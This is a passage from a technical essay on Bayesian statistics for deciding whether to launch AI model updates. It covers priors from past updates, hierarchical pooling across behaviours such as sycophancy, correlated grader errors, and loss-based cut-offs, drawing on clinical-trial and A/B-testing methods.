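| M1 | 16,800 | 20 |
| M2 | 690,919 | 9,651 |
| M3 | 0.0007 | 0.00005 |

The gains are very large, and Ng and Imbens report that the 95% intervals still contained the true effect about as often as they should. But shrinking estimates toward a value near zero is bound to help when the true effect is always zero, and always estimating zero would have produced no error at all. The harder test for a launch decision is how the prior performs when a candidate has a large true effect, and the shuffled experiments contain no such cases.

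Some of their real examples show how far a strong prior can move a result. Setting k = 0 moved the estimate for one treatment from 0.01 (interval −12 to 12) to −15 (interval −21 to −9). The new estimate lies outside the old interval. Ng and Imbens say that similar treatments had similar effects, which may justify some of this change, but elsewhere in the paper they call the k = 0 assumption unreasonable.

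A prior built from a large archive may not improve predictions. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted AI systems' success rates on new benchmarks after seeing at most 31 results. They built their prior from more than 17 million public responses but gave it the weight of only two observations, which worked best of the five weights they tried, from half an observation to 32. Raising the weight to 32 increased the average squared prediction error from 0.200 to 0.229. Even at the best weight, the learned prior did no better on average than starting from a success rate of 50%.

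One reason is that 46 of the 79 combinations of system and benchmark had no suitable record for that system, so the method used a global average instead. Results on other benchmarks may also predict results on a new one poorly. A developer comparing successive versions of one model on the same sycophancy test has much more relevant data, which could justify a much stronger prior. But the developer would need to check this, for example by predicting each past update from the ones before it.

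### Why the shape of the prior matters

The normal prior works reasonably well for a candidate that resembles its predecessors, but it can be badly wrong for one that doesn't. Suppose the candidate had given 130 sycophantic responses instead of 95. The observed regression would be 5 points, two and a half times the tolerance, with a standard error of 1.37. The excess probability would be 99% under the flat prior but only 38% under the normal prior with τ at 1.

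Under the normal prior, a true regression of 5 points is five standard deviations from the mean and so practically impossible. Most of the observed regression is therefore attributed to sampling error, and the posterior mean is 1.7 points, which is inside the tolerance, even though a true regression that small would require a sampling error of more than two standard errors.

A different prior with nearly the same overall spread gives a very different answer. Suppose 90% of updates come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and 10% from one with a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is 1.06 points, but the combined distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that large regressions are much more common than under the normal prior. An observed regression of 5 points is about 51 times as likely under the wide distribution as under the narrow one, so the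 probability that the candidate came from the wide one rises from 10% to 85%. The posterior mean is 3.6 points and the excess probability is 81%.

The table compares these priors for three possible results. The last column is for a robust prior, explained below.

| Candidate's sycophantic responses (incumbent: 80) | Observed regression | Flat | Normal, τ = 1 | Fat-tailed mixture | Robust prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
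| 95 | 1.5 points | 35% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| 110 | 3 points | 78% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| 130 | 5 points | 99% | 38% | 81% | 86% |

The fat-tailed prior is sometimes less cautious than the normal prior. It gives the original candidate a lower excess probability, because a small observed regression suggests that the candidate belongs to the majority of updates, which change very little.

Evidence from online experiments favors a fat-tailed prior. Adusumilli and colleagues report that Azevedo and colleagues found a typically fat-tailed distribution of effects across a large set of A/B tests. Adusumilli and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in 61 tests at the fashion retailer ASOS, but they advise caution because the sample is small. According to Sudijono and colleagues, Azevedo and colleagues concluded that a company whose effects have sufficiently fat tails should run many small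 tests instead of a few large ones. The reason is that even a small test will often reveal an exceptional effect.

It is not known whether regressions in AI models have fat tails, but assuming that they do not would be risky. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o looks like an outlier, and a developer with a record of ten or twenty updates may not have seen one like it yet. A normal distribution fitted only to updates without large regressions would give very little probability to the failures that the developer most needs to catch.

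Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they use control groups from past trials to supplement a new one, and many of them use a *robust mixture prior*. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) gives the formula:

robust prior = (1 − w) × prior from past data + w × vague prior.

The statistician sets the weight w in advance, as the probability that the past data are irrelevant to the new case. Bayes' rule then updates w using the new data. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) explains that the more the new data differ from the old, the more weight moves to the vague part.

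*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) illustrates this with a trial of the drug secukinumab. Eight earlier trials with 179 placebo patients led to a Beta(11, 32) prior for the placebo response rate, with a mean of about 26%. In the actual trial, one of six placebo patients responded, which agreed with the prior. In the paper's hypothetical case where four of the six responded, the original prior would have given an estimate of 31%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 44%, well below the observed 67%. The probability of four responses is 0.043 under that prior and 0.143 under a flat one. A statistician who had given the two priors equal weight would therefore have raised the flat prior's weight to 77% and estimated the response rate at about 55%.

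The robust prior in the table gives 80% of the weight to the normal prior with τ at 1 and 20% to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 20% follows an example in the documentation of *bayprior* (2026), a software package for building priors. Under this prior, the candidate with 130 sycophantic responses has an excess probability of 86%, and the original candidate has one of 6.4%, just over a 5% cut-off. Before any testing, the probability is 8.7%, so a developer using this prior and cut-off would have to evaluate an update before launching it.

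The drawback is that the developer must choose w and the width of the vague part with little guidance from past data. The choice matters most for candidates near the cut-off, but even a modest w prevents the worst error, explaining away a large observed regression.

### Too few updates, and the wrong ones

The estimate of τ is the weakest part of the calculation. Even if the developer had measured five past regressions exactly and knew that μ was zero, a 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. For an estimate of 1 point, the excess probability in the example could then be anywhere from below 0.1% to 24%. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty, and the five observed regressions, which range from −2.3 to 2.6 points, are compatible with any τ from 0 to about 3.8 points.

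The developer can average over the plausible values of τ instead of relying on a single estimate. With five exactly measured regressions and a standard vague prior for τ, the prior for the next regression becomes a Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. The excess probability in the example rises from 3.5% to 6.3%. Ng and Imbens note that their model would also produce a t-distribution if they estimated the spread of effects instead of treating it as known. Averaging is the better default for a developer with only a handful of past updates, because the 3.5% figure assumes that τ is known more precisely than so few updates allow.

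A longer record narrows the interval for τ slowly. With twenty exactly measured updates, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate. Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on experimentation at Spotify, require at least 200 past tests per program before they treat a learned prior as calibrated (*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, 2026). No AI developer has launched 200 versions of one model, but a developer may have evaluated many intermediate versions that it never released, and it could use these if it ran the same tests on them.

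Including unreleased versions would also make the record less selective. Schultzberg and Frånberg warn that an archive containing only successful tests can prevent calibration, no matter how large it is. An AI developer would have the same problem if it recorded only launched models and left out rejected candidates, such as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Suppose true regressions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer launches and records only candidates whose true regression is below the 2-point tolerance. The recorded regressions will have a mean of about −0.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, so updates will seem safer and more predictable than they are. In the example, a normal prior fitted to this record gives an excess probability of 9%, while one fitted to all candidates would give 19%.

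More elaborate fitting cannot easily fix this. Adusumilli and colleagues prove that their method still works when experimenters stopped tests early because of interim results, provided all the data are available, but they exclude cases in which experimenters withheld relevant data. The practical solution is to keep every evaluation result, including those for candidates the developer abandoned.

Even a complete record helps only if the past updates are comparable with the new one. This assumption is called *exchangeability*, and it means that, before seeing the data, the developer has no reason to expect one update to differ from another in a particular direction. Adusumilli and colleagues consider it reasonable for the ASOS tests because a single business unit ran them all, but they would not pool tests of advertising with tests of drugs.

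Li is more skeptical of shrinking every estimate toward a common average, even within one company. Doing so for 78 ASOS experiments reduced the mean squared error by only 1.2%. Li then shrank each estimate toward the average of a small group of other experiments with similar traffic patterns, size and estimated effects. This reduced the error by 27.2% and improved the estimates in 82.4% of the experiments. A developer could likewise give more weight to past updates that used a similar training method, but out of ten past updates, only two or three might be similar.

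Past updates are least informative when the training method is new. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, used thumbs ratings as a reward signal, so a record of updates made without them would have been a poor guide to it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) raises the same objection to validating automated driving with data from earlier systems, because even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can shift its behavior enough to make the earlier data unrepresentative. A developer who changes the training method should therefore increase w or τ before seeing the results. The same applies if the test prompts or the grading method have changed, since the old regressions then measure something slightly different.

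A prior built from single-change updates can be too narrow for an update that combines several changes. If each past update contained one change and τ was 1 point, an update with four independent changes would have a τ of 2 points, because variances add. In the example, doubling τ alone raises the excess probability from 3.5% to 19%.

The changes may also interact. *Rapid and Scalable Bayesian AB Testing* (Chennu, Maher and colleagues, 2023) points out that testing the parts of a message one at a time, such as its title and image, ignores how they interact. The paper's solution is to test combinations and include interaction terms in the model. This is practical for messages, which are easy to vary, but ten training changes have 45 possible pairs, and training a model for each would rarely be feasible. The developer can therefore learn little about a combined update from a record of single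 changes, and has to evaluate the update as a whole.

### The case for leaving the past out

These problems give some support to Zeloni and colleagues, who deliberately chose flat priors for AGO's release gate. They want the evidence about a candidate to come only from its own run, not from earlier versions, and they want an audit trail with no hidden information. Bhardwaj, by contrast, lists the ability to use an agent's past pass rate as one advantage of a Bayesian check.

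The worry about anchoring is justified. Under the normal prior, the candidate with 130 sycophantic responses is more likely than not to be within the tolerance, mainly because its predecessors behaved well. A robust prior removes most, but not all, of this effect. AGO's developer may also have few comparable past releases for any one client.

The concern about hidden information is easier to answer, because a developer can publish the prior along with the data behind it. *bayprior*, for example, keeps the full posterior distribution for τ and can include it in a report, so reviewers can see how much variation between past trials the analysis assumed. AGO already records changes to its cut-offs as new versions, and it could do the same with its priors. Fixing the prior before the evaluation prevents the developer from adjusting it afterwards to get a particular candidate accepted.

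A developer who uses a flat prior will probably still choose the tolerance and the number of prompts with past updates in mind, so those updates still affect the decision. *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, notes similarly that designs which claim not to borrow from past data often depend on assumed historical effects in their calibration. The paper also confirms that using past data can make decisions better or worse, depending on how well those data agree with the new results, and proposes giving less weight to past sources that look dissimilar.

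A developer can address much of AGO's concern by reporting the excess probability under both a flat prior and the learned one (35% and 3.5% in the sycophancy example). When the two figures fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, reviewers can see that the launch decision depends on the record of past updates, and can ask how many updates the record contains and which candidates are missing.

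## Pooling evidence across behaviors

Developers usually test an update for sycophancy along with many other behaviors, such as hallucination, deception and harassment. A change in training that worsens one behavior may worsen others. A *hierarchical model* therefore treats the true regressions in all the behaviors as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data, so each behavior's result affects the estimates for the rest. The arithmetic is similar to that for past updates, but the comparison group is the other behaviors in the same update.

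### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

In the simplest version, each behavior's true regression comes from the normal distribution N(g, σ²), where g is the average regression across the update's behaviors and σ measures how much the regressions vary. If the developer knows g and σ, the estimate for a behavior is the same weighted average as for past updates, with g in place of μ and σ in place of τ. The weight on the behavior's own result is B = σ² / (σ² + s²), where s is again the standard error.

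The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of patients. It describes the estimate for one subgroup as a weighted average of the subgroup's own result and the overall result.

The value of σ sets the amount of pooling. If σ is very large, B is close to 1 and each behavior is estimated on its own, which is *no pooling*. If σ is 0, all the behaviors share a single regression, which is *complete pooling*. Values of σ in between give *partial pooling*.

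Suppose the developer tests the candidate on twelve behaviors and measures a 1-point regression on each, with a standard error of 1.26 points. Each result is only 0.79 standard errors above zero, which is weak evidence of a regression on that behavior. But if the errors are independent, the average of the twelve has a standard error of 1.26 / √12 = 0.36 points. The average regression of 1 point is then 2.75 standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence that the update made the model worse in general.

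The table gives the results for any one of the twelve behaviors, with a flat prior on g.

| Approach | σ | Probability that the behavior is worse at all | Excess probability (tolerance: 2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | unlimited | 79% | 21% |
| Partial pooling | 0.5 points | 96% | 4% |
| Complete pooling | 0 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Pooling makes the developer more certain both that each behavior has worsened and that the decline is less than 2 points. At a 5% cut-off, the candidate fails on every behavior without pooling and passes on every behavior with partial pooling, even though only the pooled analysis reveals the decline. The developer needs a separate tolerance for the average decline to judge whether a small decline in all twelve behaviors is acceptable, because the 2-point tolerance applies to each behavior individually. If the tolerance for the average were 0.5 points, the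 probability that the average decline exceeds it would be 92%.

The developer should pool regressions, not behavior rates. There is no reason to expect a dangerous behavior's rate of 0.01% to resemble a sycophancy rate of 8%, and pulling the two together would distort both. Regressions may also need a common scale. Many models for drug side effects use log-odds, on which a rise from 8% to 9% is the same size as a rise from 1% to about 1.14%. That scale suits behaviors with very different rates, but the developer must convert the results back to percentage points before comparing them with the tolerance.

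### How pooling can hide a bad result

Now suppose that one behavior worsens by an observed 4 points, while g is known to be 0 and σ is 0.5 points. Without pooling, the excess probability is 94%. With pooling, B is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.59) = 0.136, so the posterior mean is 0.54 points and the posterior standard deviation is 0.46. The excess probability falls to

1 − Φ((2 − 0.54) / 0.46) = 0.1%.

With these values, a behavior would need an observed regression of more than 9 points to fail at a 5% cut-off.

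A narrow prior from past updates can also lead a developer to discount a large regression, but that prior is at least based on earlier changes in the same behavior. Here, the developer discounts a bad result on sycophancy because of good results on harassment and coding safety. Those results are relevant only if the behaviors are exchangeable. Under the FDA's test, they are not exchangeable if seeing the values without their labels would help anyone guess the labels. A developer who had just trained a model on users' thumbs ratings would probably guess sycophancy if told that one of twelve behaviors had worsened by 4 points. The regressions from such an update are therefore not exchangeable, and the simple model is wrong for them.

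### Estimating the spread and allowing for outliers

The most obvious improvement is to estimate σ instead of fixing it. Suppose the other eleven behaviors have observed regressions of −2.1, −1.5, −1.2, −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 points. With the outlier's 4 points included, the twelve regressions average 0 and have a variance of 2.50. Sampling error accounts for 1.59 of this variance, leaving 0.91 for σ², so σ is about 0.96 points. Using this estimate raises the outlier's excess probability from 0.1% to 25%, after accounting for uncertainty about g.

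With only twelve behaviors, σ is uncertain. Averaging over σ with a flat prior raises the excess probability further, to about 33%.

This remedy works only because the outlier inflates the estimate of σ. The other eleven results vary less than sampling error alone would predict, so without the outlier the estimate would be 0. One outlier has less influence in a larger evaluation. With 100 behaviors, 99 of which varied only through sampling error, the estimate of σ would be about 0.4 points and the outlier's excess probability would be below 0.01%. Adding many stable behaviors to an evaluation can therefore make the model worse at flagging the one that has changed.

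A fat-tailed distribution helps more. Suppose the developer uses the earlier mixture, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for 90% of regressions and 3 points for the rest. An observed regression of 4 points is about 15 times as likely under the wider component, so the probability that the behavior belongs to that component rises from 10% to 63%. The excess probability is then 56%.

The developer usually has to assume the fat tail, because twelve results are too few to show the shape of a distribution. Much larger datasets may not show it either. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of one to four beta distributions to AI systems' success rates on individual questions and used a standard statistical criterion to choose the number of components. With five attempts at each of 3,600 science questions, the criterion selected one component every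 time. One component may have been enough, but a criterion that penalizes complexity also tends to leave out a tail when the data contain only a few cases from it.

### Grouping related behaviors

Another remedy is to pool mainly among behaviors that are likely to change together. The best-known model of this kind comes from drug trials, which may record several hundred types of side effect. Berry and Berry proposed it in *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety*. It has three levels: the type of side effect, the body system it belongs to, and all body systems together. The model shares information across body systems but can share more within one, so a rise in nausea affects the estimate for vomiting more than the estimate for headaches.

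The review *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data* credits Berry and Berry with the first method of this kind. Such models give the posterior probability that a drug changes the rate of a side effect, or that the side effect is more common with the drug than without it. In *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials*, Xia, Ma and Carlin extended Berry and Berry's model to patients observed for different lengths of time. They value the model because it moderates extreme results that are probably due to chance.

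For an AI developer, the body systems would become families of behavior. Flattery, agreement with false claims and validation of bad decisions might form one family, and invented facts and invented citations another. Suppose the behavior that worsened by 4 points belongs to a family of three, and the other two each worsened by 2.5. If σ within the family is 0.5 points and the family's average has a flat prior, the excess probability for the first behavior is 92%, close to the unpooled 94%. For the other two it rises from 65% to 87%, because all three behaviors worsened. If the other two had not changed, the first behavior's excess probability would be only 35%, so pooling can make it harder to detect a behavior that worsens alone.

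The table collects the results for the behavior with an observed regression of 4 points.

| Treatment | Excess probability |
|---|---|
| No pooling | 94% |
| Pooling with g fixed at 0 and σ at 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Pooling with both estimated | 25% |
| Pooling, averaged over possible values of σ | 33% |
| Fat-tailed mixture | 56% |
| Family of three, others worse by 2.5 points | 92% |
| Family of three, others unchanged | 35% |

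The results depend heavily on who defines the groups and how. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* (de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024) reviews 18 methods for drug trials, 11 of them Bayesian, and names this sensitivity as a general limitation. Researchers generally agree that trial staff should assign side effects to groups before the analysis and give clinical or biological reasons. Fixing the groups in advance matters even more for AI updates, because developers have no equivalent of medicine's standard dictionary of side effects and could hide a bad result by placing it among stable behaviors.

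Some methods do not sort side effects into strict families. One in the review lets the analyst declare any two side effects to be neighbors and set how much information they share. A developer could use this for a behavior such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, which is related to both hallucination and misconduct by agents.

### Keeping severe harms out of the pool

de Abreu Nunes and colleagues describe a division of side effects into three tiers. Tier 1 holds those that the investigators specified in advance as concerns, Tier 2 holds the others that they collect routinely, and Tier 3 holds rare spontaneous reports, which experts examine one by one. Berry and Berry's model is meant only for Tier 2. Its shrinkage is useful for screening a long list of effects that nobody had particular reason to expect, but investigators test a known danger separately.

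An AI developer can do the same. A behavior that could cause severe harm gets its own evaluation, tolerance and excess probability, and good results elsewhere cannot lower that probability. This requires a larger evaluation, or a prior built from that behavior's own history. Leaving a behavior out of the pool also discards warnings from related ones, such as the evidence that raised the probability from 65% to 87% in the family of three. To keep both protections, the developer can calculate the probability with and without pooling and act on the higher figure. This will hold back more acceptable candidates, which is a reason to reserve it for the few behaviors where a missed regression would do very serious harm. A milder option is to keep every behavior in the pool and set a stricter cut-off for the most harmful ones, which leads to the harm weights in the next section.

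### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Researchers have also applied these methods to AI benchmarks, mainly to success rates rather than regressions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares a hierarchical model with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results. The hierarchical model gives each system its own beta distribution and draws the system's success rate on each task from it.

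In a constructed example, Longjohn and colleagues compared two systems on tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. System A's true success rate was 50% on every task. System B's was 52.5% on the smallest task and 50% on the others. In the sample, B answered 115 of the 200 questions correctly and A answered 100, and they tied on the larger tasks. The bootstrap's 95% interval for A's average score minus B's ran from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which included zero and so left unclear which system was better. The hierarchical model's interval ran from −2.1 to −0.3 points, entirely below zero, which correctly indicated that B was better.

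The example is weaker evidence for pooling than it seems. The prior for A was centered on a 50% success rate and the prior for B on 52.5%, each with the weight of about 4,000 questions, so the priors favored B from the start. If both priors were centered on 50% with the same weight, the interval would run from about −1.0 to 0.7 points, and the hierarchical model would not separate the two systems either.

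Longjohn and colleagues used much weaker priors in their application to a real benchmark, which covered 16 image-recognition systems and 19 tasks, each with between 711 and 73,728 test images. Individual responses were unavailable, so they simulated them from the published accuracies. The bootstrap and the hierarchical model gave nearly the same results. Both gave the leading system an average accuracy of 68.0% and put it 0.3 points ahead of the runner-up. The 95% interval for that lead, adjusted for three comparisons, was −0.1 to 0.8 points for the bootstrap and −0.3 to 0.9 for the hierarchical model. With this many images per task, sampling error is small compared with the differences between tasks, so B is close to 1 and pooling barely changes the estimates.

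The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published software for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes the method and three uses, the first of which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and put overall performance midway between them. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. A developer averaging regressions across behaviors faces the same choice, because a plain average over all prompts gives the most weight to the behavior with the most prompts.

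The second use compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, each with 257 to 3,498 questions. The hierarchical model nested each benchmark within its domain and each domain within the system. Separate t-tests and the hierarchical model both showed GPT-4o doing better on one coding benchmark, DS-1000, and one reasoning benchmark, BoolQ. On DS-1000, the hierarchical model's 95% intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. As with the image benchmark, pooling did not change the conclusions when each test was large.

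Pooling could matter when tests are small, as in the third use, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks with ten attempts at each. Systems usually passed or failed all ten attempts at a task, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each task its own success rate. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, compared a hierarchical model with three simpler methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because any model that shrinks every estimate strongly will be stable.

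In the first two uses of *HiBayES*, the prior for the spread between domains is the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Both uses had thousands of questions, which easily outweighed the prior. With 20 questions per domain and success rates near 50%, a spread of 0.1 would shrink each domain's estimated difference from the average to only about 5% of the observed difference. Luettgau and colleagues did not design this prior for regressions, but a developer might copy it. At a behavior rate of 8%, a spread of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.7 percentage points and would lower the excess probability of the 4-point outlier from 33% to about 13%.

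Luettgau and colleagues' test for equal performance is also unsuitable for a launch decision. It treats two systems as equivalent if the narrower of their two intervals lies inside the wider one. Suppose the incumbent gives 80 sycophantic responses in 1,000 and the candidate gives 3 in 30. The candidate's wide interval contains the incumbent's, so the two would count as equivalent, even though the probability that the regression exceeds 2 points is about 62% under flat priors. As with a finding of "no significant worsening", a smaller evaluation makes the test easier to pass. The developer can avoid this problem by using the same software to calculate the excess probability.

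### Multiple comparisons

The more behaviors a developer tests, the more likely it is that one will appear to have worsened by chance. If all twelve behaviors were unchanged, the largest observed regression would average about 2.1 points, which is above the tolerance. Significance tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With twelve tests, an observed regression would have to reach 3.3 points to count as significant. This prevents most false alarms, but it would miss the general decline in which all twelve behaviors worsened by 1 point.

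A hierarchical model adjusts the estimates instead of the threshold. If most behaviors have hardly changed, the estimate of σ will be small, and the model will pull extreme results toward the average. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no further correction because it estimates all the effects together. Pooling can make a large difference. Without it, a candidate with twelve unchanged behaviors would have an excess probability below 5% on all twelve in only about one in 7,000 evaluations. With pooling, if σ is fixed at 0.5 points and g is estimated from the data, this would happen about 98% of the time.

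This argument is sound if the true regressions come from the assumed distribution. In that case, about 4% of the behaviors with an excess probability of 4% will exceed the tolerance, however many behaviors the developer tests. But the error rate for unusual behaviors can be high even when the average is low. In the earlier example with g fixed at 0 and σ at 0.5, a behavior with a true regression of 4 points would pass almost every time. Pooling does not limit the false-acceptance rate for each behavior, and a developer who wants a guarantee covering all of them at once needs a different procedure.

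Even when each behavior has a low excess probability, the probability that at least one exceeds the tolerance can be much higher. In the example of general decline, partial pooling gives each of the twelve behaviors an excess probability of 4%, but the probability that at least one exceeds the tolerance is 28%. The developer can calculate this by drawing all twelve regressions together from the posterior many times and taking the fraction of draws in which any regression is above 2 points. Multiplying the separate probabilities would give the wrong answer, because uncertainty about g affects every behavior at once.

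### Shared prompts and graders

The standard error of 0.36 for the average of twelve behaviors depends on independent errors. Developers often score the same responses for several behaviors, and a sample with unusually many emotional conversations could make the candidate look worse on all of them. Longjohn and colleagues point out that when results on different tasks are positively correlated, a calculation that assumes independence understates the variance of their average. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average is

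1.26 × √((1 + 11ρ) / 12).

The standard error of the average regression is 0.53 points at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.75 points at 0.3. At the higher correlation, an average regression of 1 point is only 1.3 standard errors above zero, which is no longer convincing evidence of a general decline.

Positive correlation also makes the model shrink estimates too much. Shared errors move all the results in the same direction, so the results differ less from one another than they would with independent errors. A developer who subtracts the full sampling variance will therefore underestimate σ. With a true σ of 1 point and a correlation of 0.3, the estimate would typically be about 0.7. Twelve observed regressions of exactly 1 point, as in the example, should make a developer suspect correlated errors, because independent errors would have scattered the results widely.

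Repeated attempts at the same prompt have the opposite effect, making the estimate of σ too high. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents. If the true standard error were 1.6 points and the developer used 1.26, the model would treat the extra noise as real differences between behaviors. It would estimate σ at about 1.1 points when the true value was 0.5, and so shrink the behavior estimates too little.

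Errors from a shared grader are harder to deal with. Suppose a language model judge is more likely to flag long answers, and the candidate writes longer answers than the incumbent. Every behavior could then appear to worsen by a point. Adding more behaviors or prompts would make the developer more confident in a decline that did not happen. Human graders can also introduce shared errors. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) compares AI tutors using experts who each rated every system several times. It accounts for these repeated ratings with hierarchical regressions, because treating the ratings as independent would have overstated the certainty of the results.

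The ordinary hierarchical model does not solve these problems. *Two-stage Bayesian hierarchical modeling for blinded and unblinded safety monitoring* explains that Berry and Berry's model allows side effects to be correlated through shared parameters. This correlation accounts for similar true effects, but not for similar errors caused by a shared prompt or grader. Most of the methods reviewed by de Abreu Nunes and colleagues use only the number of patients with each side effect, so they cannot detect when the same patients had several. A table of behavior rates has the same limitation.

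The developer therefore needs to keep the result for every response and behavior, along with the prompt and the grader. When behaviors share prompts, the developer can estimate how strongly their errors are correlated by resampling whole prompts with all their behavior scores, then use those correlations in the model instead of assuming independent errors. Resampling cannot detect a judge that is biased against the candidate on every prompt. To check for that bias, the developer needs people to label a sample of both versions' responses without knowing which version wrote them, and then needs to compare the judge's errors on the two versions.

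## Weighing harms and benefits in a loss function

The 5% cut-off in the earlier sections follows the convention for significance tests and is not based on the loss a mistake would cause. A developer can instead derive the cut-off from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes: launching a candidate whose regression exceeds the tolerance, and holding back one whose regression does not.

### From costs to a cut-off

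Suppose a bad launch costs L, a needless hold costs H, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the excess probability is p, the expected loss is p × L for launching and (1 − p) × H for holding. Launching has the lower expected loss when

p < H / (L + H).

Only the ratio of L to H matters, so the developer does not have to assign an absolute value to either mistake. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the same rule for factories deciding whether a production process is good enough to approve. The table applies five of that paper's ratios to the sycophancy example, where the excess probability is 34.5% under the flat prior and 3.5% under the normal prior based on past updates.

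| Cost of a bad launch (needless hold = 1) | Cut-off | Flat prior | Normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | launch | launch |
| 4 | 20% | hold | launch |
| 9 | 10% | hold | launch |
| 19 | 5% | hold | launch |
| 99 | 1% | hold | hold |

If a bad launch and a needless hold are equally harmful, the developer should launch the candidate even with a flat prior, although it fails the non-inferiority test. With that prior, launching is right as long as a bad launch is less than 1.9 times as harmful as a needless hold. With the normal prior, the limit is about 28 times.

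Jiang and Yang suggest a ratio of 20 or more for safety-critical parts in cars, aircraft and medical devices, 5 to 10 for ordinary consumer products, and about 1 for cosmetic features. They give no data to support these ranges. For an AI update, the ratio should also depend on what the candidate improves. If the candidate fixes a serious security flaw, a needless hold does more harm, so the cut-off should rise.

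The evidence that the rule saves money is weaker than it looks. With a ratio of 20, Jiang and Yang report a 93% lower expected loss than from approving every process whose estimate meets the requirement. But the simulated process was exactly at the requirement, and the reported losses match a calculation that counts every approval, and no rejection, as a mistake. By that measure, a rule that rejected everything would have no loss. In their other results, the rule lowers the loss for processes just below the requirement and raises it for those just above.

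The calculation can include a third action. In Benavoli and colleagues' example for comparing classifiers, a wrong decision has a loss of 20 and making no decision has a loss of 1. Deciding then has the lower expected loss only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20, which reproduces their 95% rule. For a launch decision, the third action could be human review or further testing.

The same arithmetic gives the losses that existing cut-offs imply. AgentAssay's example passes a candidate below 10% and fails it above 95%. If an inconclusive result has a loss of 1, these cut-offs are right when a wrong pass has a loss of 10 and a wrong failure has a loss of 20. AGO's defaults, which promote below 50% and block from 80%, are right when a wrong promotion is as bad as 2 reviews and a wrong block is as bad as 5. Both sets of cut-offs therefore imply that blocking a good candidate is at least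 twice as bad as releasing a bad one, which their designers probably didn't intend. Schultzberg and Frånberg show that, for many loss functions, choosing error rates for a conventional test also amounts to choosing a ratio of losses.

### When the size of the regression matters

With fixed losses, a regression of 2.1 points counts as much as one of 10 points, and a regression of 1.9 points counts as harmless. Stucchio (2015) also objects to the probability of error because it "treats all errors as equally bad", in *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO*, a white paper for a company that sells A/B testing software.

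The simplest alternative is a linear loss, in which every percentage point of regression does the same amount of harm. The expected loss then depends only on the posterior mean. If the developer sets the tolerance of 2 points where the harm equals the update's benefit, it should launch when the mean is below that tolerance. The sycophancy example passes with either prior, since the mean is 1.5 points with the flat prior and 0.58 with the normal one.

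Under a linear loss, the spread of the posterior doesn't affect the decision. A posterior mean of 1.5 points leads to a launch whether the standard deviation is 0.1 points or 5. Ignoring the spread is correct if harm is proportional to the number of bad responses, because the chance that the regression is worse than expected is offset by the chance that it is better. But combining a linear loss with a narrow normal prior is risky, because the developer would launch even the candidate with 130 sycophantic responses, whose posterior mean under that prior is 1.7 points.

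In *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, Goldberg and Johndrow (2017) applied a linear loss to eBay's A/B tests from 2016. In their model, launching a change gains or loses its true effect on revenue, and not launching it gains nothing. They used the year's tests to estimate a fat-tailed prior centered on a revenue change of −0.02%. For a test with the median standard error of 0.3 percentage points, the best rule was to launch any change with an observed gain above about 0.04%, which corresponds to a one-tailed p-value threshold of 0.45 instead of the usual 0.05. For a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and a test with standard error s, they proved that the best threshold is −μs²/τ², which is zero if changes have no effect on average.

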